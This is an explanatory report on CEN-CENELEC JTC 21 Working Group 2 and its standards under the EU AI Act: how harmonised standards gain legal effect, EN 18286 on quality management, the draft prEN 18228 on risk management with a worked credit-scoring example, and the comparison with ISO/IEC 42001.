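# CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Working Group 2 and the AI Act standards on quality and risk management

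## The working group and the legal effect of its standards

Working Group 2 (WG 2), "Operational aspects", is a group of experts that drafts European standards for organisations that build AI systems. The standards cover how these organisations should manage quality and risk, and how they or an outside body should check that a system complies with the EU's AI Act. WG 2 belongs to JTC 21, the joint technical committee on artificial intelligence that the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) founded in June 2021. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and places its main product requirements on high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in education, employment and law enforcement. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a system, or has one developed,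 and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name.

WG 2's most important product so far is EN 18286, a standard on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it on 30 July 2026 as the first published standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, it gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Official Journal of the EU published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A risk management standard, prEN 18228, exists in draft, and a text on conformity assessment is in preparation.

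### From request to citation

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and publishing a document does not make it binding. Their standards gain legal effect through a procedure that the EU has used in its product legislation since 1985. The legislator writes only essential requirements into the law and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support that law. The European Commission explained how this works for the AI Act in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was examining a complaint about the process. EN 18286 was the first WG 2 text to complete the procedure.

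The Commission begins with a standardisation request, a formal decision that lists the standards it wants and the legal provisions they must cover. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but they accepted this one. A working group then proposes a project and writes the text. WG 2 launched its proposal for a quality management project in the spring of 2024, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a bulletin on JTC 21's work for which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) provides the secretariat. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 16 October 2024 in *Artificial intelligence*. Commission officials follow the drafting as observers. Seven had registered with JTC 21 when the Commission answered the Ombudsman. They explain the law to the experts and look for defects that would block citation, but they have no vote and do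 not draft.

Once a draft is mature, CEN and CENELEC open the Enquiry, in which the public may comment and the national standards bodies vote. The Enquiry on prEN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, and closed on 22 January 2026, according to the calendar in ETUC's *Artificial intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). People in a member country may comment even if they do not belong to their national body, though some countries close their own consultations before the European deadline. The working group then resolves the comments, and the revised draft normally goes to a Formal Vote of the national bodies. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards. For EN 18286, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" on 11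 June 2026. The standard was adopted on 12 July.

At this point EN 18286 was a European standard without legal effect under the Act, and the Commission still had to assess it. For many laws the Commission hires outside consultants to check standards, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff in the AI Office, with support from its Joint Research Centre. They use a checklist that the Commission and CEN-CENELEC agreed for the consultants. A standard must be coherent with the legislation without interpreting it or unsuitably repeating it, leave no room for arbitrary choices, and contain tests that others can reproduce. Another criterion is that requirements should cover the design and properties of the product, not a company's competence or resources. This criterion fits quality management standards poorly because they cover how a company organises itself, but the Commission still accepted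 EN 18286. The Commission has also moved part of the checking to an earlier stage. ETUC reported that Commission representatives said at JTC 21's plenary in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before the Enquiry.

The last step is citation, the publication of the standard's reference in the Official Journal. For EN 18286, this came two days short of two years after the project started. Citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means that anyone who follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Public authorities can still disprove conformity, but the burden of proof is on them, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards explains.

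Use of the standard remains voluntary even then. A provider may ignore EN 18286 and use its own documents to show that its quality management meets the Act, but it must do so without the presumption. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. Every harmonised standard has an Annex Z, a table that matches its clauses to the articles of the law. Where a standard covers an article only in part, Annex Z must list what is missing. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails.

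The recitals of the Commission's 2025 request describe the presumption in Article 40 of the Act as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. That range excludes Article 17, which covers quality management, part of WG 2's work. The Commission nevertheless told the Ombudsman that it had examined whether an existing international standard could give a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so it evidently thinks the presumption can extend to quality management.

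In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice of the EU treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. The European Commission reads both judgments as applying only once a standard has been cited, and therefore not to drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

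The presumption of conformity is already in place, but the duties it covers do not yet apply. The amending regulation reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The Act will take full effect in 2028.

### What the Commission asked WG 2 to write

Three articles of the Act define WG 2's task.

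- Article 9 obliges providers of high-risk systems to run a documented risk management process throughout the life of the system. This is the subject of prEN 18228.
- Article 17 obliges them to keep a quality management system, that is, documented policies, procedures and responsibilities by which they ensure that their systems comply. EN 18286 supports this article.
- Article 43 determines how a system's conformity is to be assessed before it reaches the market, either by the provider itself or with an independent body. WG 2 is drafting a conformity assessment framework for it.

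The Commission has requested these standards twice. It adopted the first request, M/593, more than a year before the Act became law, so CEN and CENELEC had to base their work on a proposal that Parliament and the Council were still negotiating. The second request, M/613, repealed and replaced the first, although some catalogues list it as an amendment.

| | C(2023)3215 (M/593) | C(2025)3871 (M/613) |
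|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 22 May 2023 | 23 June 2025 |
| Legal basis for the content | Proposal for the AI Act | Final text of the AI Act |
| Deadline for the standards | 30 April 2025 | 31 August 2025 |
| Progress reports | Every six months | Every three months |
| Expiry of the request | 28 February 2026 | 28 February 2027 |

The two requests require essentially the same work from WG 2. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) leaves the scope of the list in Annex I unchanged from 2023. Three of its ten items concern WG 2: risk management (item 1), quality management, including the monitoring of systems after sale (item 9), and conformity assessment (item 10). For items 1 to 9 the Commission wants harmonised standards "and if necessary" other deliverables, such as technical specifications, but for item 10 it accepts harmonised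 standards "or" other deliverables. CEN and CENELEC could therefore satisfy the request on conformity assessment with a document that never becomes a harmonised standard.

The Commission mainly revised Annex II, which sets the requirements for each text, to bring it into line with the final Act. The risk management standard must use the Act's definition of risk (the combination of the probability of harm and its severity) and cover every element of Article 9. The quality management standard must cover every element of Article 17. No item in the list covers technical documentation (Article 11), so the other standards must cover it, "particularly" the one on quality management. The conformity assessment text must provide for both self-assessment and third-party assessment. For both quality management and conformity assessment, the drafters must consider the costs for small and medium-sized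 firms.

The decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025 for both the standards and the final report. This gave CEN and CENELEC only ten weeks from the decision's adoption, and WG 2 had no harmonised standard ready by then. The Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides from the JTC 21 secretariat, instead puts the new deadline in August 2026.

### WG 2 within JTC 21

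CEN and CENELEC take technical decisions at three levels. A technical board, on which each country has one representative, oversees the technical committees, which set up working groups. JTC 21 is a technical committee with five working groups. Its secretariat is at Danish Standards, the Danish national body. WG 1 is a strategic advisory group that also looks for gaps and contradictions between the other groups' texts. WG 3, on engineering, handles datasets, bias, logging and computer vision. WG 4 handles foundational and societal matters, including a two-part framework that covers transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. WG 5 handles cybersecurity. WG 2 must coordinate its work with these groups because the 2025 request requires all ten areas to form one system.

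National standards bodies appoint the experts who draft a standard, but only the bodies vote on the finished draft. Most bodies have a "mirror" committee to prepare their position; Germany's for EN 18286 is a DIN committee called "Foundational standards and conformity". The final vote is weighted, according to *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), training material from the Norwegian body Standard Norge, and once a European standard passes, national bodies must withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. CEN's members are the national bodies of 34 countries, while the roughly 200 people who registered for JTC 21's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025 came from 22 European countries. Several countries therefore have a vote on texts that they may have had little part in discussing.

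### International texts and the list of documents

Part of WG 2's output comes from outside Europe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and JTC 21's mandate includes considering its standards for adoption. The Vienna Agreement between ISO and CEN and the Frankfurt Agreement between IEC and CENELEC make this possible. A European committee can adopt an international standard in full, which then becomes an "EN ISO/IEC" standard after an Enquiry among the European members. It can also refer to an international text in a standard of its own, or develop a document jointly with the international committee. JTC 21 and SC 42 are jointly developing a taxonomy of AI methods under ISO/IEC's lead.

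Adoption makes an international text a European standard, but the text gives a presumption of conformity only if it passes the Commission's assessment and is cited, like any other standard. For example, WG 2 put ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for an organisation's AI management system, to Enquiry for direct adoption from 20 November 2025 to 12 February 2026, although the Commission had already judged it unsuitable for Article 17. The Commission has become stricter about the use of international standards. Its first request, *Durchführungsbeschluss der Kommission vom 22.5.2023 über einen Normungsauftrag* (2023), noted that CEN and CENELEC could adopt certain ISO and IEC standards and asked for full consistency with European values. The second request says that harmonised standards should not build on international ones unless they are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach,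 including its definitions.

The group's catalogue page, iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21/WG 2*, reports five published standards, but it describes three published texts and two drafts, which suggests that the count includes the drafts. One of those drafts has since become EN 18286. The list below also includes the projects from the newsletter.

| Document | Origin | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management system | WG 2 | Published July 2026, cited October 2026 |
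| AI management system (ISO/IEC 42001) | SC 42 | Published as a European standard |
| Guidance on managing AI-related risk | SC 42 | Published as a European standard |
| Review of conformity assessment methods for AI | European | Published as a technical report |
| prEN 18228, risk management | WG 2 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment framework | WG 2 | In preparation; Enquiry planned for February 2026 |
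| Risk catalogue | WG 2 | Start of work planned for 2026 |

Only the first of these has completed the whole procedure under the Act. The two SC 42 texts and the technical report may help a provider organise its work, but following them creates no presumption of conformity.

### Who leads the group

CEN-CENELEC's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) lists Sebastian Hallensleben as chair of JTC 21, Kim Skov Hilding as its secretary, and Patrick Bezombes as its vice-chair and the convenor of WG 1, as of February 2024. Hilding was still secretary in September 2025.

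There is less evidence about who leads WG 2. A convenor leads a working group, whereas a project editor looks after the text of one standard. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association that represents small and medium-sized firms, holds the post of convenor of WG 2. StandICT.eu, an EU initiative that funds European experts to work on standards, lists Christian Grafenauer of Germany as "convenor" beside EN 18286 in *Artificial intelligence* and beside the risk management draft in *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Since both projects belong to WG 2, the shared title suggests that he leads the group rather than edits either text. Grafenauer probably holds the post on behalf of Small Business Standards, but this is an inference from two separate statements, neither of which confirms the other.

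The project editors' names, and any change of convenor since 2021, remain unconfirmed. StandICT.eu also lists Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug of Germany beside prEN 18228, but this does not prove that she is an editor. Such questions are hard to settle from outside because CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct restrains participants from disclosing one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Even on the committee's internal platform, the only affiliation shown is the national body that appointed the expert. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

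## Risk to people in the draft risk management standard

WG 2 first had to settle what "risk" means in prEN 18228, its text for Article 9, because many companies already use standards that define it differently from the Act.

### Two meanings of risk

ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be a gain as well as a loss. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI-related risk that CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2024, builds on ISO 31000. The AI Act instead defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and Article 9 concerns harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination. According to the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), a set of webinar slides,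 the Act's definition matches other EU product legislation and ISO/IEC Guide 51, a guide to writing safety standards.

The same hazard can be a low risk under one definition and a high risk under the other. Suppose a recruitment tool rejects some qualified applicants because long illnesses have left gaps in their CVs. An employer with twenty good applicants for each post can still fill it, so the effect on its objectives is small. The rejected applicants lose the chance of a job and may have suffered discrimination, so the risk is high under the Act's definition. A week-long outage of the tool would have the opposite result, because hiring would stall but hardly anyone would suffer harm.

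ISO 31000 allows an employer to list fair treatment among its objectives or to count the fines that discrimination may bring. Either way, the employer decides how much weight to give the harm from discrimination and can offset it against gains elsewhere.

The two documents differ less in their procedures than in their definitions. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) lists steps that include identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks, followed by monitoring and review, and prEN 18228 has a similar sequence. A company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 can probably keep much of its routine, but it must reassess each hazard from the perspective of the people affected.

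The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house research service, compared the international standards with the Act in its *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* and found that they covered the requirements only in part. The Commission's slides include the JRC's more detailed objections to ISO/IEC 23894: it defines risk differently from the Act, focuses too much on organisations and too little on products, offers guidance where the Act needs requirements, and has technical gaps. JTC 21 declined to develop the risk standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", as ETUC reported in September 2024.

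### From Article 9 to the clauses of the draft

The project began on 9 April 2024, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The British standards body BSI posted the original proposal, which called for requirements that would "mirror at least Article 9". WG 2 finished a draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the Enquiry, while a change of scope was still awaiting approval.

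That change narrowed the text. An older scope statement, still available in Slovenian in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, included effects on organisations, the market and society. The standard was also to provide methods for determining whether a provider's measures would lead to an acceptable level of risk. The scope of the Enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and excludes "risk faced by organizations". ISO 31000 appears only in an informative annex, which creates no requirements.

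The clause headings follow Article 9 closely, and the table below matches them to its paragraphs. Annex ZA will contain the official comparison with the Act.

| Clauses of prEN 18228 | Task of the provider | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | Set up the process, the criteria for acceptable risk, a plan and a file | Paragraphs 1 and 2 |
| 6 | Identify hazards and estimate the risks | Paragraph 2(a) and (b) |
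| 7 | Evaluate the risks | Paragraph 2(b) |
| 8 | Test the system | Paragraphs 6 to 8 |
| 9–10 | Control the risks and evaluate what remains | Paragraphs 2(d) and 5 |
| 11–12 | Review the process, collect information after sale and act on it | Paragraph 2(c) |

To identify risks, the provider starts with the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then looks for hazards, which are potential sources of harm, and for hazardous situations, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to them. In the recruitment case, the hazard is a model that treats gaps in a CV as a sign of poor performance. The hazardous situation arises when someone with a gap caused by illness applies, and the harm occurs when the tool rejects that person. The provider estimates the probability and severity of the harm, then compares the result with its own criteria.

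Where a risk is too high, Article 9 prescribes an order of measures, which the draft calls the "hierarchy of risk control". The provider must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. For risks that it cannot eliminate, it must add protective measures where appropriate. It must also give deployers, the organisations that use the system, the necessary information and, where appropriate, training.

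Testing helps the provider choose these measures and check that the system complies. The Act requires the provider to define metrics and probabilistic thresholds before it tests, and to finish testing before the system reaches the market. The draft adds a separate check that the provider has implemented each measure and that it works. The provider must then judge the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall. After sale, the provider may have to return to any earlier step because of new information.

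Article 9 also requires providers to consider effects on minors and other vulnerable groups. The draft counts everyone under 18 as vulnerable, as well as people whose livelihood depends on the system's decisions. Vulnerability can be temporary, for example after the loss of a job.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 Joint Research Centre brief that expresses its authors' views, asked for much of this, including a focus on individuals, a product-based approach, coverage of the whole life cycle, and tests showing that risk measures work. The draft follows all four requests, at least in its scope and structure. The brief also asked for explicit criteria and priorities that providers must observe, but the draft leaves these more open.

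### Who decides which risks are acceptable

The draft, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. iTeh Standards' *Medical devices* (2019) describes the same arrangement in ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft also takes its definition of a risk management file from ISO 14971.

Bisconti and Galisai (2026) give the main argument for this choice in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*. A standard for all sectors cannot contain thresholds that suit every sector, because a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They therefore want general standards to specify the methods and evidence, and separate sector profiles to set the thresholds. A clinical profile, for example, could set the minimum share of sick patients that a triage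 system must detect. The JRC likewise accepted that the standard need not prescribe specific risk measures for every system.

This argument depends on the sector profiles. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, lists the main JTC 21 projects. They include guidance on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, but nothing specific to credit, recruitment or education. Until someone writes profiles for these fields, providers in them have to find their own numbers.

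Critics object to leaving that decision with the provider. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out that the Act's requirements are deliberately open-ended and make the provider responsible for judging the level of risk. Lawmakers expected standards to fill this gap, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to answer the legal and political questions involved. The draft defines an acceptable risk as one accepted "based on the current values of society", yet the company that sells the system sets the criteria and gains from lenient ones.

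Article 9 of the Act requires design measures as far as they are technically feasible, so a provider cannot stop once it has met its own criterion. How far this duty reaches is disputed. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined the Commission's original proposal, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", and considered it unworkable if read narrowly. They preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and were more open about the value judgements involved. The final wording still refers to feasibility.

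The case against a single set of levels is convincing, since no number could suit both a triage system and a recruitment tool. But it does not justify letting every provider choose what it measures, because a standard could leave the threshold open and still require, for example, separate results for each affected group.

### A credit-scoring example

Credit scoring is an example of why this matters. The Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

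A lender uses an AI system to assess loan applications from 10,000 people who would repay, 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B. Few members of group B appear in the training data, so the system wrongly refuses 15% of the applicants in group B, compared with 5% of those in group A. The provider can change the system in two ways.

| Version | Wrongly refused in A | Wrongly refused in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
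| Current system | 400 (5%) | 300 (15%) | 700 |
| Option 1 | 240 (3%) | 300 (15%) | 540 |
| Option 2 | 480 (6%) | 160 (8%) | 640 |

Suppose the provider's criterion allows the system to wrongly refuse at most 10% of creditworthy applicants. Every version passes if the provider applies this limit to all applicants together, but only option 2 passes if the limit applies to each group separately. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone can check them, but they lead to different products.

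Adding up the harm does not settle the choice between the options either. If every wrongful refusal is equally severe, option 1 is better because it causes 100 fewer. If the provider gives refusals in group B a greater weight, *w*, option 2 causes less total harm when 480 + 160*w* is smaller than 240 + 300*w*, that is, when *w* is greater than about 1.7. The provider cannot determine by testing the system whether a weight of 1.7 is too high or too low.

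The law may rule out the trade-off. If the groups differ by ethnic origin, EU law permits a neutral practice that puts one group at a particular disadvantage only if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Fewer total errors would not by themselves meet that test. Option 2 may also be unlawful, depending on how the provider achieves it. Better data on group B would raise few objections, but a separate cut-off score for each ethnic group could be direct discrimination.

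Even the percentages are uncertain. A lender does not normally find out whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so it has to estimate the errors, for instance by lending to a random sample of people the system would refuse.

Article 9 of the AI Act lets providers combine its risk management process with risk procedures that other EU laws require. A bank that did so would need to assess risks to people separately, because its existing procedures measure what bad loans cost the bank.

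### Fundamental rights as a form of harm

WG 2 adapted the product safety vocabulary to such cases. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to health, property or the environment. The draft adds interference with fundamental rights, and it counts damage to property or the environment only where this can affect people's health or rights. Interference does not require a loss. Someone who reads another person's data without consent interferes with that person's privacy, even if nothing further happens and the person never finds out. So a creditworthy applicant who suffers discrimination has been harmed, even if they get a loan elsewhere the next day.

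The draft also distinguishes absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, with which the law permits interference under certain conditions. A low probability cannot make interference with an absolute right lawful. For a qualified right, the provider has to examine the legal conditions before it can call the remaining risk acceptable. An informative annex, which sets no requirements, discusses how to set criteria for interferences with rights. The draft defines severity as a measure of a hazard's possible consequences, which gives little help in assessing an interference that has no further consequences, though the draft does not require a numerical score.

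*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a JRC finding that the AI Act standards are the only ones under the EU's common framework for product law that have to integrate fundamental rights, and that this creates new problems for the bodies that assess conformity. For example, an assessor trained to check whether a machine's guard stops a blade is less well placed to judge whether a difference in refusal rates is justified.

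Defenders can reply that the law already grades effects on rights. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the Act uses possible damage to fundamental rights as a criterion for classifying systems as high-risk. Human rights organisations use similar tools. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published a guide to fundamental rights impact assessments in December 2025. According to ETUC, organisations following the guide should consider the severity and likelihood of negative impacts and involve the people who may suffer them. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, after interviewing providers and users of AI in fields such as employment and law enforcement, also considers a rights-based approach feasible.

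The credit example supports part of this defence. A product safety process would make the provider look for the weakness in the data, measure the errors and test a remedy, all of which help group B. The process cannot establish whether the remaining difference is lawful, so someone with legal expertise has to judge that before the provider compares any totals. The draft provides for consultation with affected people or their representatives and treats their perceptions as relevant but not decisive. JTC 21 is also planning a technical report on fundamental rights impact assessment.

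### Links to other JTC 21 standards

Under Article 8, providers must take their risk management into account when they meet the Act's other requirements. The risk standard therefore relies on other drafts for much of the technical detail. In the credit example, the provider would use prEN 18284, on datasets, to measure how well the training data represent group B, and prEN 18283, on bias, to assess and treat unintended bias in the data or the model. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports that the dataset draft makes the bias draft part of its own requirements. The JRC wanted data measures to respond to the risks the provider has identified, so the data work also depends on the risk management.

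Human oversight could mean that a loan officer reviews refusals. The JRC wanted the oversight standard to include tests of whether such a step reduces the risk, which is doubtful if the officer accepts every score. Standards on accuracy and robustness should help the provider choose metrics and test how the system copes with errors or unusual inputs. The JRC did not expect the accuracy standard to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every system, so a provider may well find another procedure there instead of the number missing from the risk standard. prEN 18282 covers cybersecurity, which matters because an attacker could corrupt the training data, and prEN 18228 recognises cyber threats as possible hazards.

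The only document that prEN 18228 makes part of its own requirements is prEN 18229-1, which it lists under the title "Logging, transparency and human oversight". JTC 21 has since split that draft, and Portail Qualité's list gives part 1 as logging alone, part 2 as transparency and part 3 as human oversight. WG 2 will have to correct the reference if it still wants the risk standard to include requirements on oversight. The list has no part on accuracy and robustness, which was part 2 in February.

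### Enquiry and status in late 2026

The Enquiry on prEN 18228 began on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months after the due date in iTeh Standards' catalogue. WG 2's two previous Enquiries, on prEN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001, each lasted twelve weeks. At that length, this one would have ended on 30 July. In Germany, DIN published a bilingual edition on 11 September and took comments until 11 November, so either the European Enquiry ran for longer than twelve weeks or DIN collected comments after the Enquiry had closed.

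The DIN and iTeh Standards catalogues don't list a result for the vote. DIN's project page still listed the text as a draft in early November, and iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes measures that would allow CEN and CENELEC, after a positive Enquiry vote, to skip the Formal Vote and leave the comments for the next version. Objections to the treatment of fundamental rights or acceptable risk might then not affect the first edition.

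## Quality management, ISO/IEC 42001 and conformity assessment

Article 17 requires thirteen elements in a provider's quality management system (QMS), including the risk process of Article 9. EN 18286 is WG 2's standard for this system. National standards bodies sell the final text, but the full Enquiry draft of October 2025, prEN 18286, is public on the website of the Greek standards body ELOT. Most public knowledge of the clauses comes from that draft.

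### Quality as compliance

ISO 9001, the general international standard on quality management, focuses on the customer. Its companion vocabulary, ISO 9000, defines quality as the degree to which the inherent characteristics of something fulfil requirements, including expectations that customers never state. WG 2 adapted this definition for the draft of EN 18286, which leaves out "degree" and "inherent", inserts "regulatory" before "requirements", and no longer counts implied expectations as requirements. According to a note, quality includes the legally required protection of health, safety and fundamental rights.

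A tool that ranks CVs may satisfy the employers who buy it because it saves them days of reading. But if it penalises gaps left by illness, it may breach the Act's requirements, and if it does, it lacks quality in the sense of EN 18286 even if the employers are satisfied. A slow tool with a clumsy interface can have quality in this sense if it complies. ISO 9001 also obliges companies to meet the laws that apply to their products, so the two standards overlap, but its aim is to satisfy the buyer, who in this case is the employer rather than the applicant.

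The definition leaves "quality" with little to refer to when a provider sells no high-risk systems, because Article 17 does not apply to that provider. *EN 18286* (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026), a set of webinar slides from BSI, which is also a certifier, estimates that an auditor could fully assess such a provider against about 47% of the standard's clauses. Another 37% would need reinterpretation, and the remaining 16%, the regulatory core, would have no content to assess.

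WG 2 seems to have noticed the problem. The draft's scope covered organisations that provide AI systems in general. *dnaSRPS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS), reproduces the later scope, under which the standard is primarily for organisations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

### From Article 17 to the clauses

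Clauses 4 to 7 and 10 of the draft cover the organisation's strategy, management, planning, resources and reviews, while clauses 8 and 9 cover each AI system from the first idea to its use by customers. Annex ZA matches these clauses to Article 17(1) as follows.

| Article 17(1) | Element of the QMS | Clauses of prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Strategy for compliance, including changes to systems | 4.4, 9.3 |
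| (b) | Design and design verification | 8.3 |
| (c), (d) | Quality control, testing and validation | 8.4 |
| (e) | Standards and other technical specifications | 4.4 |
| (f) | Data management | 8.5 |
| (g) | Risk management system | 8.1 |
| (h) | Monitoring after sale | 9.4 |
| (i) | Reports of serious incidents | 9.5 |
| (j) | Communication with authorities, customers and others | 7.3 |
| (k) | Record-keeping | 4.5, 8.7 |
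| (l) | Resources and security of supply | 7.1, 9.2 |
| (m) | Responsibilities of management and staff | 5.3 |

A provider first identifies the legal requirements and decides which of its AI systems the QMS will cover. It then chooses how to meet each of the Act's essential requirements, such as human oversight or accuracy. It can use a cited harmonised standard, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself), another standard, or its own solution. If it chooses another standard or its own solution, it must justify the choice and produce objective evidence that the system meets the requirement.

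Under Clause 8, the provider turns these choices into product requirements, which must be complete, unambiguous, testable and free of conflicts. The provider writes test plans with numerical limits or other verifiable criteria, and it must finish validation before the system reaches the market.

The provider also needs a procedure for changes, because a substantial modification can trigger a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn in use, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, along with the tests and limits that will apply. After sale, it monitors each system for as long as anyone uses it. If it finds a reasonably plausible link between the system and a serious incident, it must report to the authorities within two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days in other cases.

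The provider cannot satisfy point (g) through EN 18286 alone. Annex ZA covers that point only if the provider's risk management system complies with Article 9, and the standard for such systems, prEN 18228, is still a draft. Article 17(2) lets providers adapt the QMS to their size. The annex marks this provision as "not covered", although the draft's introduction allows for such adaptation.

The draft says it is "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about a recruitment system, but only in an example attached to a recommendation. The annex on how to consult affected people is informative, so it creates no requirements.

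The draft's main topics remained after the Enquiry. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), a summary of the British edition, lists life cycle controls, supply chains, incident reporting and consultation on fundamental rights, as well as the comparisons with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. The numbering probably changed. Naderi and colleagues refer to subclauses 7.4, 8.9 and 9.7, but clauses 7, 8 and 9 of the draft end at 7.3, 8.7 and 9.6. A provider preparing for an audit should therefore not rely on the draft's clause numbers.

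### Would ISO/IEC 42001 have been enough?

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies and processes with which an organisation governs its development or use of AI. Supporters of using it under Article 17 argue that it already exists, applies internationally, allows certification and would spare firms from running a second management system. The European Commission rejected the standard because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

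ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023, before WG 2 had proposed its own project. But the Enquiry on the European adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 opened three weeks after the one on prEN 18286, so using the existing text was no faster in practice. Supporters of adoption could reply that WG 2 might have started it much earlier if the Commission had been willing to accept the result. That may be true, but it matters much less now that EN 18286 has been published.

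According to *EN 18286* (2026), a comparison by the certification company SGS, organisations that develop, provide or use AI can apply ISO/IEC 42001 in any sector or country. A company with customers in Europe, Japan and Canada can therefore show all of them the same certificate. But because the standard is written for all these organisations, it cannot contain the duties of a provider under one EU law. Naderi and colleagues find nothing in the standard that corresponds to the Act's requirements for a compliance strategy, reports of serious incidents or communication with authorities.

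Organisations can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers their management system and does not establish that a particular AI system complies with the Act. BSI presents EN 18286 as certifiable too, so certifiability is hardly an advantage of the international standard. Certifiers have a commercial interest in this, since they can sell audits against both standards.

The claim about a second system is the hardest to judge because it is half right. Naderi and colleagues rate the overlap as high for management responsibility, planning, support, documentation and review. According to notes in the draft, WG 2 also adapted the clauses on top management, quality policy, objectives and corrective action from ISO/IEC 42001. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, a law firm's commentary, says the draft's requirements are designed to integrate with existing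 management systems. A certified firm can therefore keep a single system, but it has to extend it.

The Commission's objection about risk is based on the difference between effects on an organisation's objectives and harm to people. The objection needs some qualification, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an assessment of how an AI system may affect individuals and society. However, the organisation takes the results into account in its own risk assessment and selects its controls accordingly. The draft of EN 18286 separates the two kinds of risk, with risks to the working of the QMS in clause 6.1 and risks to people in clause 8.1, and includes a note against confusing them.

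The objection about ISO/IEC 42001's objective is stronger. An organisation can meet that standard by governing AI responsibly according to aims and controls that it has largely chosen itself, whereas EN 18286 requires it to ensure that each system in a defined set complies with the Act. A firm could include compliance with the Act in its aims under ISO/IEC 42001, but an auditor would be checking the firm's own interpretation of Article 17, and two certified firms might have quite different procedures. The Commission's reply gives its conclusion without a clause-by-clause comparison, but the gaps that Naderi and colleagues list support that conclusion, because ISO/IEC 42001 would have needed substantial additions to cover Article 17.

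The Slovenian standards institute SIST (2026) lists the draft European adoption as prEN ISO/IEC 42001. It keeps the title of the 2023 international standard, which, unlike the title of EN 18286, does not mention the AI Act. Adoption gives Europe a common edition that national bodies must publish as their own standard, but it still does not make an existing certificate evidence of compliance with Article 17 or create a presumption of conformity.

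### What a certified firm would have to add

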